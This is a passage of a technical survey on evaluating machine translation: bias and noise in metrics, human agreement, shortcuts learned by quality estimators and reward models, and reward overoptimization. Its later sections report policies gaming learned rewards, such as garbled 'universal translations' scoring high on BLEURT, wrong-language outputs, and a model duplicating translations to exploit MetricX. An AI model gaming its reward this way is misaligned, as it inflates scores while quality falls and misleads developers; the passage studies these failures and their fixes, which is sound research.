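| chrF | 12.4% | 1.0 | 10.5 | 0.9 |
| BLEU | 14.1% | 0.8 | 12.7 | 0.7 |

Nearly all the error is bias, so a larger test set would hardly help these metrics. The bias was much worse in summarization. ROUGE, a standard metric that counts word overlap, picked the wrong system in 29.6% of pairs, almost entirely because of bias.

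Unlike metrics' errors, human raters' errors shrink as they rate more segments. Wei and Jia calculated that BERTScore ranked translation systems as accurately as 600 human judgments per system. They also simulated a "perfect annotator", who gives each translation the average score it would get from many raters. BERTScore matched about 300 judgments per system from this annotator. Even a perfect annotator needs to rate many segments, because a system translates some sentences better than others. By the same calculation, about half the variance in a single crowd worker's scores was noise, and the rest came from real differences between translations.

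Small differences between systems take far more human ratings to detect. Distinguishing two systems that differ by 1 point out of 100 would take at least 10,000 judgments, even from a perfect annotator. The five best Chinese-to-English systems of 2019 were within 3 points of each other. BERTScore showed a statistically significant difference for over half of the system pairs where human ratings did not, but a biased metric can also produce significant differences that are wrong.

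Wei and Jia assume that the human ratings, most of which came from crowd workers and researchers, are unbiased. The professional ratings that Freitag and colleagues collected in 2021 cast doubt on this assumption because they showed that WMT's raters had undervalued good human translations. Wei and Jia acknowledge the problem. If the raters share a bias, a metric with the same bias will look unbiased in this analysis.

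### Why agreement on single translations is low

One cause is disagreement between raters. In *LQM* (2026), which adapts MQM to use more detailed linguistic categories, two people annotated each of 377 translations. They usually found the same errors (an F1 of 0.82 for overlapping spans) but agreed less on how severe those errors were. Their agreement was 0.43 on severity and 0.68 on the broad error category, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

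Severity affects the score most. In the meeting example, the translation with "cancelled" had a penalty of 7. If a second annotator called "cancelled" a minor error, the penalty would fall to 3. A rival translation with a penalty of 5 would rank above it for the first annotator but below it for the second, although both marked the same words.

Annotators also overlook errors. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) had professional translators correct existing annotations, which came from the same translator, a colleague or an automatic system. This second pass produced better annotations. Most metrics are trained and tested on labels from a single pass.

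A second cause is that strong systems produce translations of similar quality. Suppose one translation is 4 points better than another, and a metric and an annotator each have the noise from the example above. Each picks the better translation 56% of the time, so if their mistakes are independent, they agree only 51% of the time. With a difference of 20 points, each would be right 76% of the time and they would agree on 64% of pairs. Agreement rises because the difference in quality is larger, even though both raters are as noisy as before. The systems in WMT's competitions range from small open models to the best commercial ones, and the large gaps between them make many system-level comparisons easy.

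Small differences in quality often come from minor errors, where automatic annotation is weakest. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found that models agreed with people less about minor errors than about major ones.

The effect of long segments is harder to judge. WMT used single sentences until 2024 and has used longer passages since. With a longer passage, an annotator may have to weigh a mistranslation at the start of one version against three clumsy phrases at the end of another. But longer passages also give more evidence. If a passage has ten sentences and the noise in each is independent, averaging across the sentences raises the chance of identifying the better version from 56% to 67%.

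One entry in the 2025 competition, SEGALE-QE, scored long segments sentence by sentence and averaged the results, giving the worst possible score to any sentence the translator had omitted or added. It reached 0.509 on segments, compared with 0.524 for the reference-free version of MetricX-25, which scores the whole passage at once and builds on the same Gemma model. Splitting the text didn't clearly help, though the two entries may differ in other ways. Because the 2025 texts were longer and harder than before, we can't tell from these results how much each change contributed.

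The remaining cause is the metric's own error. A competition tests every metric on the same close pairs and long passages, against the same raters, so differences in their results must come from the metrics themselves. In 2026, for instance, COMETKiwi did far worse than Gemini 3.6 Flash on the same segments. But this comparison doesn't show how much of Gemini's remaining disagreement with people comes from its own errors, because no metric can predict an annotator's random mistakes.

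### A second annotator as the yardstick

A second person's ratings of the same translations give a rough idea of what is achievable. Suppose an annotator's score is t + e, where t is the average score that many annotators would give and e is independent noise. The correlation between two annotators is then

R = Var(t) / (Var(t) + Var(e))

A metric that always produced t would have a correlation of √R with one annotator. In the 2024 test of ESA, R was 0.48, so even this ideal metric would reach only 0.69. A metric that correlates with t at 0.8 would reach 0.8 × 0.69 = 0.55, which is higher than the second annotator's 0.48 but well below the maximum of 0.69.

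*Hy-MT3* compares TransRubric, Tencent's LLM judge, with ten annotators. The annotators scored 651 translations between Chinese and English, three for each source text. Translation experts then revised the scores, and the average of the revised scores served as the correct answer. TransRubric picked the better of two translations 59.9% of the time. The annotators averaged 54.7%, and only three of them beat TransRubric, the best with 61.3%. The test probably favoured the annotators, since the correct answers were based on their own scores. With 651 pairs, the margin of error is about 4 points, so TransRubric was probably better than the average annotator, but the test can't show whether it was better or worse than the best ones.

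In the same experiment, ten people's scores for one translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points, compared with 3.3 for ten runs of TransRubric. *Hy-MT3* presents the smaller spread as greater stability, but the comparison is uneven. People differ in strictness and taste, whereas runs of the same models share whatever biases those models have, so the runs' scores can be consistent and still wrong.

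WMT's second annotators in 2025 also make it possible to compare humans and metrics on the worst translations. Lavie and colleagues called a translation catastrophic if the first annotator scored it below 10 out of 100, then measured how well the second annotators and the metrics detected these translations. The table shows F1 scores in percent for translation from English. The organizers set each metric's threshold to maximize its F1 on this same data, which favors the metrics.

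| Target language | Second annotator | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 | Source-only sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 98 | 84 | 77 | 76 |
| Serbian | 86 | 74 | 73 | 8 |
| Bhojpuri | 78 | 39 | 61 | 18 |
| Icelandic | 46 | 54 | 49 | 26 |
| Estonian | 24 | 23 | 19 | 14 |
| Russian | 13 | 15 | 16 | 13 |

In the first three languages, some systems had used the wrong language, dialect or script. Speakers agreed that these translations were useless, but the metrics often missed them. The 76% for Egyptian Arabic means little, because flagging every translation would achieve the same score if about 61% of them were catastrophic. Claude 4 did almost no better than flagging everything.

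For Icelandic and Russian, both LLM judges beat the second annotator. But in Russian, the second annotator did no better than a metric that was not given the translation. The two annotators hardly agreed on which few translations deserved very low scores, so beating one of them by two or three points doesn't show much.

A metric that exceeds human agreement is therefore closer to the raters' average opinion than a single rater is, at least on the translations in the test. This may justify replacing one hurried annotator with a metric, but it doesn't show that the average opinion is right. If most raters prefer literal translations, the average includes that preference, and a metric trained on their scores can predict it very well. Average agreement can also hide rare failures that every speaker of the language would notice, as it did for Serbian. According to Lavie and colleagues, people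 are still clearly better than metrics at marking the exact location and severity of errors.

### Random and systematic errors in a reward

A reward model that compares several answers to the same prompt is doing the segment-level task, so a judge chosen for its system-level score of 0.849 may rank the answers to any one prompt poorly. *PEAR* (2026) trains an estimator for such comparisons, which reads a source and two translations and predicts which translation is better and by how much. Training also encourages the predicted difference to change sign when the translations are swapped.

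But a policy learns from many prompts, which restores some of the benefit of averaging. Suppose a policy translates some idioms word for word and others by their meaning, and translating by meaning is 4 points better. With the noise from the earlier example, the reward favours the better choice on 56% of idioms. Over 400 idioms, it almost certainly favours translating by meaning overall. But if the reward model overrates literal translations by 5 points, the policy will learn to translate literally, and more training will make this more certain.

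The mathematics is the same as for the offset c(x) in the section on training. Write the reward as q + b + e, where q is the true quality of the output, b is an error that depends on the output, and e is noise with an average of zero whatever the output is. The average policy-gradient update is then

Σ π(y | x) (q + b) ∇ log π(y | x) = ∇ (average q + average b)

The noise e drops out, although it makes individual updates less accurate. The error b stays, and training raises it along with quality.

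This argument is too favourable to reward models for two reasons. First, a trained reward model usually gives the same output the same score every time, so strictly speaking all its errors belong to b. They behave like noise only if they are scattered over outputs in a way that the policy can't learn to repeat. Second, errors need repeated examples to cancel out. If a rare word appears in only three training prompts, the reward has only about a 60% chance of favouring its better translation overall.

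Best-of-n selection chooses an output for each prompt separately, so it can't average out the metric's errors across prompts. Suppose eight candidate translations differ in true quality with a standard deviation of 10, and the metric's error has a standard deviation of 20. The winner's score will be about 32 points above average, but its quality will be only about 6 points above average. Selecting with a perfect metric would raise quality by about 14 points. Selection still helps when the errors are independent and normal, but most of the winner's score advantage comes from metric error.

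Two early experiments with translation systems support the part of the argument about noise. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber trained a system that coped well with realistically noisy simulated ratings, and Kreutzer and colleagues improved theirs with a weak reward estimator. But simulated raters, unlike a fixed reward model, make new random mistakes each time, and Kreutzer and colleagues measured their gains with automatic metrics.

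A recent training run shows that a biased reward may make translations worse in some languages. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) describes a Cohere translation model trained in five steps, the fourth of which was reinforcement learning with an LLM judge as the reward. Average quality across 14 languages rose from 71.3% to 76.2% and then 80.1% over the first three steps, but was 80.0% after reinforcement learning. That step improved scores in some respects, especially for preserving meaning, but lowered them in a few languages with little training data. The researchers blame the judge's weakness in those languages. A short final round of training on preference pairs, aimed at the problem languages and skills, raised the average to 81.8%.

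Purely random errors would more likely have left translation quality in those languages unchanged, though very noisy updates can also damage a policy. The run had no control in which a better judge supplied the reward, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. The quality figures also came from an LLM judge, which may have missed damage that people would notice. A cleaner test would train the same policy with two rewards that match human judgments equally often on single translations. The errors in one reward would be random, and those in the other would be concentrated in one language or style.

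Developers also face this trade-off when they choose training labels. Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues also wanted their model to detect errors and estimate quality. Training it only on human annotations barely improved on the baseline, perhaps because the annotators were inconsistent, so they used annotations from a strong LLM judge instead. Consistent labels are easier to learn from, but a model trained on the judge's labels will learn its consistent mistakes, and collecting more labels from the same judge won't correct them.

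## Shortcuts that estimators learn from ratings

Human raters compare a translation with its source, but their ratings also correlate with simpler features of the texts. For example, complicated sources tend to get worse translations, and clumsy translations tend to get lower scores. An estimator can learn to predict ratings from these features without comparing the two texts. Its predictions will then match human ratings only where the same patterns hold.

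### Estimators that see half the input

Sun, Guzmán and Specia (2020) tested for this in *Are we Estimating or Guesstimating Translation Quality?* by hiding part of the input. They fine-tuned multilingual BERT, a pretrained encoder, on eight data sets from WMT's 2018 and 2019 QE tasks. The label was the amount of editing a professional needed to correct the translation, from 0 (none) to 1 (a complete rewrite). For each data set, they trained one estimator on the sources and translations together, one on the sources alone and one on the translations alone. The table shows the full estimator's correlation with the labels on five of the data sets, and how much of it remained with only one text.

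| Data set | Both texts | Source only | Translation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English, 2018, statistical system | 0.70 | 62% | 81% |
| English to Czech, 2018, statistical system | 0.61 | 88% | 96% |
| English to German, 2018, statistical system | 0.60 | 71% | 100% |
| English to German, 2019, neural system | 0.42 | 95% | 91% |
| English to Russian, 2019, neural system | 0.44 | 75% | 96% |

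On five of the eight data sets, estimators given only the translation reached at least 90% of the correlation they reached when given the source as well. But without the source, an estimator can't detect that "Thursday's meeting has been cancelled" is a mistranslation of an Italian sentence that used *rinviata* ("postponed").

The data let estimators do well by using shortcuts. Much of the English-to-German text came from software manuals, with many sentences like "Click X to go to Y". About 37% of the translations contained a double quotation mark, and 74% of those needed hardly any editing, so an estimator could do well by rating those translations highly. Bad translations were also rare. In the 2019 English-to-German test, 16% of translations had a label above 0.3, and the estimator predicted a value that high for only about one in seven of them. The labels also counted edits regardless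 of how serious the error was. In one English-to-Chinese example, the translation turns "figurehead" into "statue". Correcting this takes one edit, but annotators who scored the translation for quality gave it 24 out of 100.

Sun and colleagues then paired translations with the wrong sources and changed the labels to 1. The correlations, previously between 0.42 and 0.70, fell to between −0.04 and 0.05. (A correlation with a constant label is undefined, so they presumably mixed in other examples.) These estimators evidently did not compare the meanings of the source and the translation. But their training data contained no mismatched pairs, so the experiment doesn't rule out that the same encoder could have learned to do so from better data.

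### Why ignoring the source pays

Suppose a rating is the sum of three independent parts: the difficulty of the source (40% of the variance), the fluency of the translation (30%), and its faithfulness (30%). An estimator that predicts difficulty and fluency perfectly but ignores faithfulness has a correlation of √0.7 ≈ 0.84 with the ratings. Among translations of one source, difficulty is constant, so fluency accounts for half of the remaining variance and the correlation is still √0.5 ≈ 0.71. Grouping translations by source segment therefore removes the benefit of predicting difficulty, but an estimator can still score well by judging only fluency.

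Predicting how hard a sentence is to translate is useful, as long as nobody mistakes the prediction for an evaluation of the translation. *PreQuEL* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2022) predicts how well a system will translate a sentence before the system translates it, which can avoid producing a bad translation. WMT's organizers used a source-only estimator to pick difficult texts for their 2025 test.

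### Sentinel metrics

Perrella and colleagues turned partial-input estimators into a permanent check on WMT's competition, the sentinel metrics in the previous section's results. A sentinel has the same design and training data as an ordinary estimator, but with one or more inputs removed. They built three, one limited to the source, one to the translation and one to the reference. Each is a small network on top of the encoder XLM-R, trained with squared error, first on DA ratings from 2017 to 2020 and then on MQM scores. If a sentinel ranks above metrics that receive every input, either the test rewards shortcuts or those metrics are poor.

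On WMT's 2023 data, the sentinel metric, which uses only the translation output, averaged 0.626 over the six segment-level tests. COMET and BLEURT-20, two trained metrics that also use the reference translation, both averaged 0.622. For Chinese to English, grouping by segment moved the sentinel from third place to eleventh, tied with BLEU.

Perrella and colleagues also tested whether the leading metrics had learned the same shortcuts. When they pooled all segments, XCOMET-Ensemble's scores correlated with the source-only sentinel at 0.75 and with human scores at 0.65. Three other leading metrics showed the same pattern. Factors other than shortcuts could explain part of this pattern. Perrella and colleagues point out that the sentinels and these metrics have similar designs and training data. Human scores also contain random error, which lowers every metric's correlation with them. Even a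 perfect metric would correlate with difficulty, because hard sources get worse translations on average.

A sentinel can also be an altered version of a real metric. Perrella and colleagues added tiny random numbers to GEMBA-MQM's scores. This breaks ties at random and can't improve the metric's judgement. Yet in a test without human ties, the altered metric would have ranked second and the original second to last, which showed that WMT's accuracy formula favours finely graded scores.

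### A sentinel ahead of COMETKiwi

In WMT's 2025 results, the output-only sentinel scored higher than COMETKiwi, which also takes the source as input. The sentinel scored 0.494 on segments and 0.572 on systems, compared with 0.484 and 0.526 for COMETKiwi. On segments, the sentinel scored higher than 26 of the 44 other automatic raters in the main results, including all twelve general language models that Lavie and colleagues prompted as judges.

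Reading the source thus gave COMETKiwi no visible advantage. A model that never saw the source ranked translations of these segments slightly better.

COMETKiwi may still use the source. The sentinel trained on WMT ratings up to 2022, while COMETKiwi's ended in 2019, so the newer ratings may have made up for the sentinel's lack of a source. Other estimators seem to benefit from the source. MetricX-25 reached 0.524 without a reference, though it is also a much larger model.

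Accuracy with ties also overrates the output-only sentinel. Dilanni and Deutsch report that on WMT's 2024 data, the sentinel ranked sixth by that measure but between tenth and sixteenth by three others.

Giving a finished metric the wrong source is a more direct way to test whether it uses the source. *How to Evaluate Speech Translation with Source-Aware Neural MT Metrics* (2025) describes a test in which researchers shuffled the sources. COMET's new scores still correlated with its original scores at about 0.98 or higher, apparently because it relied almost entirely on the reference it was also given. For MetricX, the correlation fell as low as 0.42, so the source clearly affected its scores.

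### Challenge sets

Averages over ordinary test data can hide a shortcut that works most of the time. *Machine Translation Meta Evaluation through Translation Accuracy Challenge Sets* (Moghe, Fazla and colleagues, 2025) criticizes evaluations that give only such averages, because they don't reveal a metric's particular strengths and weaknesses. To build a challenge set, researchers instead choose one kind of error and collect or write examples in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Often these are pairs of translations that differ only in that error, and the test is whether the metric scores the one without the error higher.

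WMT has outside teams do this in three rounds. A team submits sources, translations and references, the competing metrics score them, and the team analyses the results.

*ACES* (2022) includes examples in which the reference is ambiguous and only the source shows which translation is right. For instance, the Italian source might have *la direttrice*, a female director, where the English reference has only "the director", which doesn't rule out "the male director". Reference-based metrics relied too heavily on the reference in these tests. Most metrics that seemed to ignore the source strongly favoured one of the two readings rather than choosing at random.

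Lavie and colleagues summarize the challenge sets that four teams submitted in 2025. One of these, CoDrift, contains 3,326 examples of translations that begin correctly and then continue with fluent but irrelevant text. Its makers used a language model to vary the continuation's length and how close it stays to the topic. COMETKiwi, MetricX and ReMedy often gave these translations high scores. Juraska and colleagues had trained MetricX-24 on fluent translations of the wrong sentence, but such training may not help when the first half of a translation is right.

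GAMBIT+ tests for gender bias. Its sources mention an occupation without revealing the person's gender, and each has a masculine and a feminine translation that should get the same score. All ten metrics in the analysis gave the two versions significantly different scores. But with more than 8,500 sources per language pair, even a trivial difference would be statistically significant, so the size of the difference matters more. The average gap, on a normalized scale, was under 4% for the Polycand and Polyic metrics, over 70% for rankedCOMET and over 100% for UvA-MT.

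Most metrics scored masculine forms higher overall, but often scored feminine forms higher for occupations such as nursing, midwifery and cleaning. UvA-MT scores a translation by the average probability of its tokens, so it probably scores whichever form is more common in its training text higher. RankedCOMET replaces COMET's scores with ranks, which can turn a tiny difference in score into a large difference in rank.

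The effect of length is harder to separate from that of actual errors. On the 2023 Chinese-to-English data, Perrella and colleagues found that XCOMET-Ensemble almost never scored a translation of more than 400 characters above 0.9, although annotators rated many of these as perfect or nearly perfect. Longer translations did contain more errors on average, so the metric was right to score them lower overall, and an ordinary correlation wouldn't reveal the bias. The training labels may be partly responsible, since MQM penalties grow with the length of the text.

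Trained estimators also do worse on kinds of text and languages that were not in their training data. Lavie and colleagues warn that these estimators tend to follow the average quality of each language, and so are likely to mark down any translation into a language with little data. The SSA-MTE challenge set contains nearly 13,000 human ratings for 11 language pairs involving African languages. Most metrics had a rank correlation below 0.4 with these ratings, and for Portuguese to Emakhuwa the correlations were about 0.1. ChrF, which is not trained on ratings, did about as well as MetricX-25.

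### Output in the wrong language

The 2025 competition contained an unplanned challenge set because some systems translated into standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, into a mixture of languages instead of Bhojpuri, or into Serbian in Latin script instead of Cyrillic. These outputs account for many of the catastrophic translations, discussed in the previous section, that leading LLM judges missed. The table gives F1 scores, in percent, for other metrics.

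| Evaluator | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second annotator | 98 | 78 | 86 |
| COMETKiwi | 84 | 58 | 55 |
| MetricX-25, without references | 77 | 45 | 51 |
| Output-only sentinel | 80 | 54 | 32 |
| TASER, without references | 76 | 36 | 23 |
| chrF | 80 | 36 | 17 |

TASER without references was among the best metrics at ranking systems in 2025 (0.833), but for Serbian it did worse than the output-only sentinel. A judge that scores mainly on meaning may barely penalize a faithful Serbian translation in the wrong script. The result for chrF is harder to explain, because Latin text shares hardly any characters with a Cyrillic reference and should score near zero.

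COMETKiwi did better here than in the overall ranking, with 55% for Serbian compared with the sentinel's 32%. But a program can catch the wrong script by counting Cyrillic letters, so a developer doesn't need a learned metric for that. Distinguishing Egyptian from standard Arabic is harder.

### Shortcuts in reward models and judges

Reward models and LLM judges often favour longer answers, polished formatting and a confident tone. Judges that compare two answers may also favour one because of its position in the prompt. Models can learn some of these biases from human preferences. A longer answer often contains more information, and a rater who can't check a claim may go by how confident it sounds. But if the developer randomizes the order of the two answers, their positions carry no information about quality.

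Length bias does more harm in reward models than in translation quality estimation. Translations of the same sentence have similar lengths, so the bias shifts their scores by similar amounts and mostly cancels out when they are compared. Answers to the same request can range from a sentence to several pages, so length can decide which one scores highest.

Guessing the difficulty of a prompt can't help a reward model predict which of two answers people preferred, because the guess shifts both scores equally. Average reward still varies predictably from prompt to prompt. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) describes a small model whose predictions of this average had a rank correlation of 0.7 to 0.8 with the real values. Using the predictions to choose informative prompts made RLHF training 1.24 times as fast.

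Reward models can also favour familiar text. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that they give slightly higher scores to answers from the language model they were built on. The researchers compared several reward models on the same answers, so differences in answer quality can't explain the result.

Researchers can test whether a judge relies on its instructions by hiding them. *Omni-Reward* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers asked judges for their preferences without giving them the evaluation criteria, then supplied the criteria and asked again. With the criteria, accuracy was lower on examples the judge had originally gotten wrong than on those it had gotten right, by 26% for GPT-4o-mini and 19% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The judges may have kept to their original preferences despite the instructions. But examples that a judge gets wrong without criteria are probably harder, so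 shortcuts may not explain the whole difference.

### Scoring answers without the prompt

The closest equivalent of the source-free test is to hide the prompt and score the answers alone. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) ran a similar test on reward models and LLM judges. It used HelpSteer, a set of answers that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and replaced each prompt with a fixed instruction such as "Please respond." The correlation between the average score a model gave a prompt's answers and their average human rating was between 0.40 and 0.58 with the real prompts, depending on the model, and between −0.03 and 0.15 with the fixed instruction.

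This suggests that the models depended on the prompt far more than the 2020 estimators depended on the source. But Sun and colleagues trained new estimators on the reduced input, while Modrzejewski and Radzikowski retested models that were already trained, and the odd instruction alone may have disrupted those models. The correlations also compare averages for different prompts, not two answers to the same prompt. A closer replication would train a reward model on answers alone and count how often it gives the higher score to the answer people preferred.

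Scores still clustered by the original prompt after the researchers replaced it. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, 55% to 60% of the variance in HelpSteer scores was between prompts, and replacing the prompts changed this share by less than 6 percentage points. The clustering must therefore come from the answers, since answers to the same prompt share a topic and often have a similar length or style. For human ratings, the share was only 26%. The models evidently respond to some features of the text more strongly than people do, though this experiment doesn't identify which ones.

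### Attempts to remove shortcuts

Sun and colleagues responded to their findings by building a better data set, MLQE. It has 10,000 Wikipedia sentences for each of six language pairs, with more varied vocabulary and more bad translations. Annotators scored the translations for quality instead of correcting them, so one serious error could lower the score sharply. Sun and colleagues left it to later work to test whether a partial-input estimator would still do well on MLQE. COMETKiwi was trained partly on an extended version, MLQE-PE, and still finished behind the output-only sentinel in 2025, so the better data may have helped but was not enough.

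Another approach is to control for a known shortcut. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (2022) reports promising first results from this approach in metrics for summaries and dialogue. Developers of judges can control for position by presenting each pair of answers in both orders and averaging the results. The translation estimator PEAR builds a similar idea into its training. This works because the right result of a swap is known in advance. Length is harder to control for because nobody knows exactly how much higher a longer answer should score.

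*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes InfoRM, a method that is also meant to remove unknown shortcuts. The reward model compresses each answer into a smaller representation, and training penalizes it for keeping information that doesn't help predict human preferences. This can filter out accidental patterns. But if raters usually preferred the longer answer, length does help predict their preferences, so the penalty doesn't discourage the model from using it.

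Removing too much of a prompt's influence can also do harm. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried to cancel that influence by generating twelve extra answers to each prompt and subtracting their average score from every candidate's score. This doesn't change the ranking of answers to the same prompt. But they also kept the highest-scoring 30% of answers across all prompts, as a developer might when selecting training data. There, the subtraction lowered the average helpfulness of the selected answers for all six of the main reward models they tested, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on the 0 to 4 scale. Some prompts had better answers than others, and the subtraction had removed that information.

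Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models on human ratings, with and without a term that matched each prompt's average score to its average rating. At the larger of two model sizes, the term raised the average rating of the selected answers by 0.12 points but lowered accuracy within prompts from 76.1% to 75.3%. A developer might accept that trade-off for filtering a data set, but not for best-of-n selection.

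## Training a translation model against a quality estimator

An estimator's shortcuts do limited harm while the outputs it scores resemble its training data. But a translation model trained on the scores starts to produce different outputs. This can lead to overoptimization, a case of Goodhart's law in which the score keeps rising while quality falls. Translation researchers have recorded several such failures in enough detail to show how they develop and what prevents them.

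### From BLEU to learned rewards

Developers of statistical translation systems routinely tuned them to raise BLEU, and researchers later used BLEU as a reward for neural systems, with small gains. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (Shu, Yoo and Ha, 2021) trained systems for four language pairs on a smoothed version of BLEU, and BLEU rose by less than one point on each. One likely reason is that BLEU often gives several candidate translations the same score. If two candidates differ only in words that the reference doesn't contain, the reward favours neither.

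Shu and colleagues also tried BLEURT, a metric trained on human ratings that compares a translation with a reference. Their system produced ten candidates for each source sentence, and training raised the probability of the candidate with the highest BLEURT score relative to the one with the lowest. For Japanese-to-English translation, BLEURT rose from 0.154 to 0.202, while BLEU fell from 28.8 to 20.8.

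Crowd workers saw little difference between the new translations and the original system's, although BLEU had fallen by eight points, a drop that would normally suggest a ruined system. Over three language pairs, they judged that the new translations conveyed the meaning better in 24% of comparisons and worse in 22%, and that they left out less in 23% and more in 17%. With about 150 comparisons, either gap could be chance. Shu and colleagues also examined 40 new translations that BLEURT scored much higher than the original system's but BLEU scored lower. They judged 25 better and 5 worse, and concluded that training had not simply exploited BLEURT.

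Two years later, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) showed in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* that it could. They trained systems in six translation directions on one metric at a time, shifting probability towards the higher-scoring of twelve candidates. From English to German, BLEURT rose by 15% while BLEU fell to zero. Two nearly identical outputs made up 1,075 of the 3,003 test translations. Both were garbled German hotel reviews praising the location and the staff. One of them scored 0.87 on BLEURT against the reference "123", and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you." Yan and colleagues call such text a universal translation because it scores well against any reference. A second metric, BARTScore, rewarded a system for repeating "Mallorca!" about twenty times.

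The policy could easily produce hotel reviews because the training data contained many of them. BLEURT's own training data may have had the same bias. BARTScore uses the probability of the text under a language model, and simple repetition can have a high probability.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Shu and colleagues translated only into English, and Yan and colleagues found no collapse in that direction either. Yan and colleagues' runs into English reached their highest BLEURT score after 100 to 550 training steps, compared with 5,750 for English to German. A metric that is usable as a reward for one target language can therefore fail badly for another.

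### A QE model as the reward

BLEURT needs a reference, so it can train a policy only on sentences that someone has already translated. He et al. used QE models instead, so they could train on source-language text alone. Each round of the best-of-eight training loop described in the first section used 1,024 sentences. They tried three QE models, two policies and two groups of languages, and found overoptimization in most of these settings.

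One example is a Chinese heading about how to drink Red Label whisky. The estimator COMET-QE-DA gave a correct English translation a score of 2.84. A version that added five invented rules, such as never drinking alone, scored 5.60. A German translation scored 4.58, although the task was to translate into English. The estimator receives the source and the output but not the name of the target language, so it cannot directly detect this error, but that doesn't explain why the German translation scored higher than the correct English one.

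He and his colleagues then added two checks. One identifies the language of each candidate, and the other compares the candidate's length with the source's. A candidate that fails either check gets a reward of minus infinity, so the loop never selects it if another candidate passes. The table shows one of the worst cases, in which the policy was NLLB, a translation model with 1.3 billion parameters. Each cell gives the score before training, after training on the estimator alone, and after training with the penalties.

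| Direction | COMET | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|
| English to Ukrainian | 83.1 → 85.2 / 84.5 | 70.2 → 72.5 / 71.3 |
| Ukrainian to English | 71.1 → 64.7 / 77.7 | 62.7 → 33.2 / 67.0 |
| Ukrainian to Czech | 73.2 → 70.5 / 83.1 | 61.5 → 29.7 / 70.3 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 57.3 → 73.8 / 72.0 | 43.4 → 30.1 / 55.1 |
| Average | 71.2 → 73.6 / 79.3 | 59.4 → 41.4 / 65.9 |

Without the penalties, average BLEURT fell by 18 points while COMET rose by 2.4. The rise in COMET came mostly from Czech-to-Ukrainian translation, where BLEURT and chrF both fell sharply. When He and colleagues read the outputs, they found many in the wrong language. COMET uses a reference translation, but its design and training data resemble those of COMET-QE, so both models probably give overly high scores to translations with the same errors. A developer who monitored only COMET would have thought the run had succeeded.

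The penalties did not help everywhere. When Llama 2 was the policy for the same languages, BLEURT rose from 58.6 to 69.6 without the penalties and to 69.5 with them. With the estimator UniTE-MUP, NLLB got slightly worse on English, German and Chinese even with the penalties (61.2 to 60.5). He et al. suspect errors that neither rule covers.

Professional translators judged the penalized Llama 2 system at least as good as its starting point in 92.5% of cases from English to Chinese and 87.3% from Chinese to English. These figures include ties, and nobody rated the systems that had collapsed. Still, the ratings are better evidence of real improvement than a rise in a related metric.

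### How a rare error takes over

Suppose one translation in a thousand is in the wrong language, and the estimator always scores it above the correct ones. With eight samples per sentence, the chance that at least one has the error is 1 − 0.999⁸, or 0.8%. The error therefore appears in 0.8% of the selected translations. If fine-tuning makes the policy repeat it at that rate, the next round starts from 0.8%. When the error's initial share is p, its share after n rounds is

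1 − (1 − p)^(8ⁿ)

which gives 0.8%, 6.2%, 40% and 98% after the first four rounds.

The error spreads more slowly in real training, because one round of fine-tuning only partly changes the policy and the estimator doesn't overrate every faulty output. But it still spreads whenever the estimator selects it more often than chance. Random selection would leave its share at 0.1%. He and colleagues observed a similar pattern, in which wrong-language and wrong-length outputs stayed rare through the early and middle rounds and could then increase sharply.

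This also explains why an ordinary test of the estimator can miss the problem. If one output in a thousand has the error, a test set of a few hundred translations may not include it, and overrating one or two such translations would hardly change the estimator's agreement with people.

### Gaps in newer estimators

Newer estimators have similar faults. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained language models on scores from MetricX-24, which they chose for its strong results in WMT's 2024 competition. In a preliminary experiment, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to write every translation twice. MetricX-24 can accept a reference translation, which it reads as extra text after the translation being scored, so it apparently treated the second copy as a matching reference. Larger models didn't learn to repeat their translations, but they exploited MetricX-24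 in other ways.

MetricX scored three outputs for an English sentence about gymnastics that should have been translated into Chinese. On its scale from −25 to 0 (perfect), a Korean translation got −2.4, an English paraphrase got −3.1, and a Chinese translation with invented material at the end got −2.1, the best score of the three. xCOMET gave the Korean translation 97.9 out of 100.

Liu and colleagues designed a reward called WALAR to close these gaps:

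r(x, y) = −25 if y is in the wrong language, otherwise MetricX(x, y) + 20 · F(x, y)

F measures how well the words of the source and the translation match. A multilingual encoder pairs words with similar meanings in context. Precision is the share of the translation's words that are paired, recall is the same share for the source, and F is their harmonic mean. If a ten-word translation matches nine words of a ten-word source, precision and recall are both 0.9, and F adds 18 points to the reward. If the translation then adds five invented words, precision falls to 0.6 and F to 0.72, which adds only 14.4 points. This 3.6-point drop can outweigh a small gain in the MetricX score.

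The policy could raise F by copying source words into the translation, because they would match perfectly. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues use a program that masks words in other languages before calculating F. F still misses some serious errors. In the Italian sentence about the postponed meeting, "cancelled" would probably still match *rinviata*, so the reward would depend on MetricX to penalize the mistranslation.

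They tested each part of the reward on LLaMAX3, a multilingual model with 8 billion parameters, over 1,414 translation directions. The last column shows spBLEU, a version of BLEU for many languages that counts matching pieces of words.

| Reward | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | spBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.7% | 83 | 17.3 |
| MetricX only | 92.4% | 40 | 2.4 |
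| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79 | 13.0 |
| Full WALAR reward | 4.4% | 65 | 19.5 |

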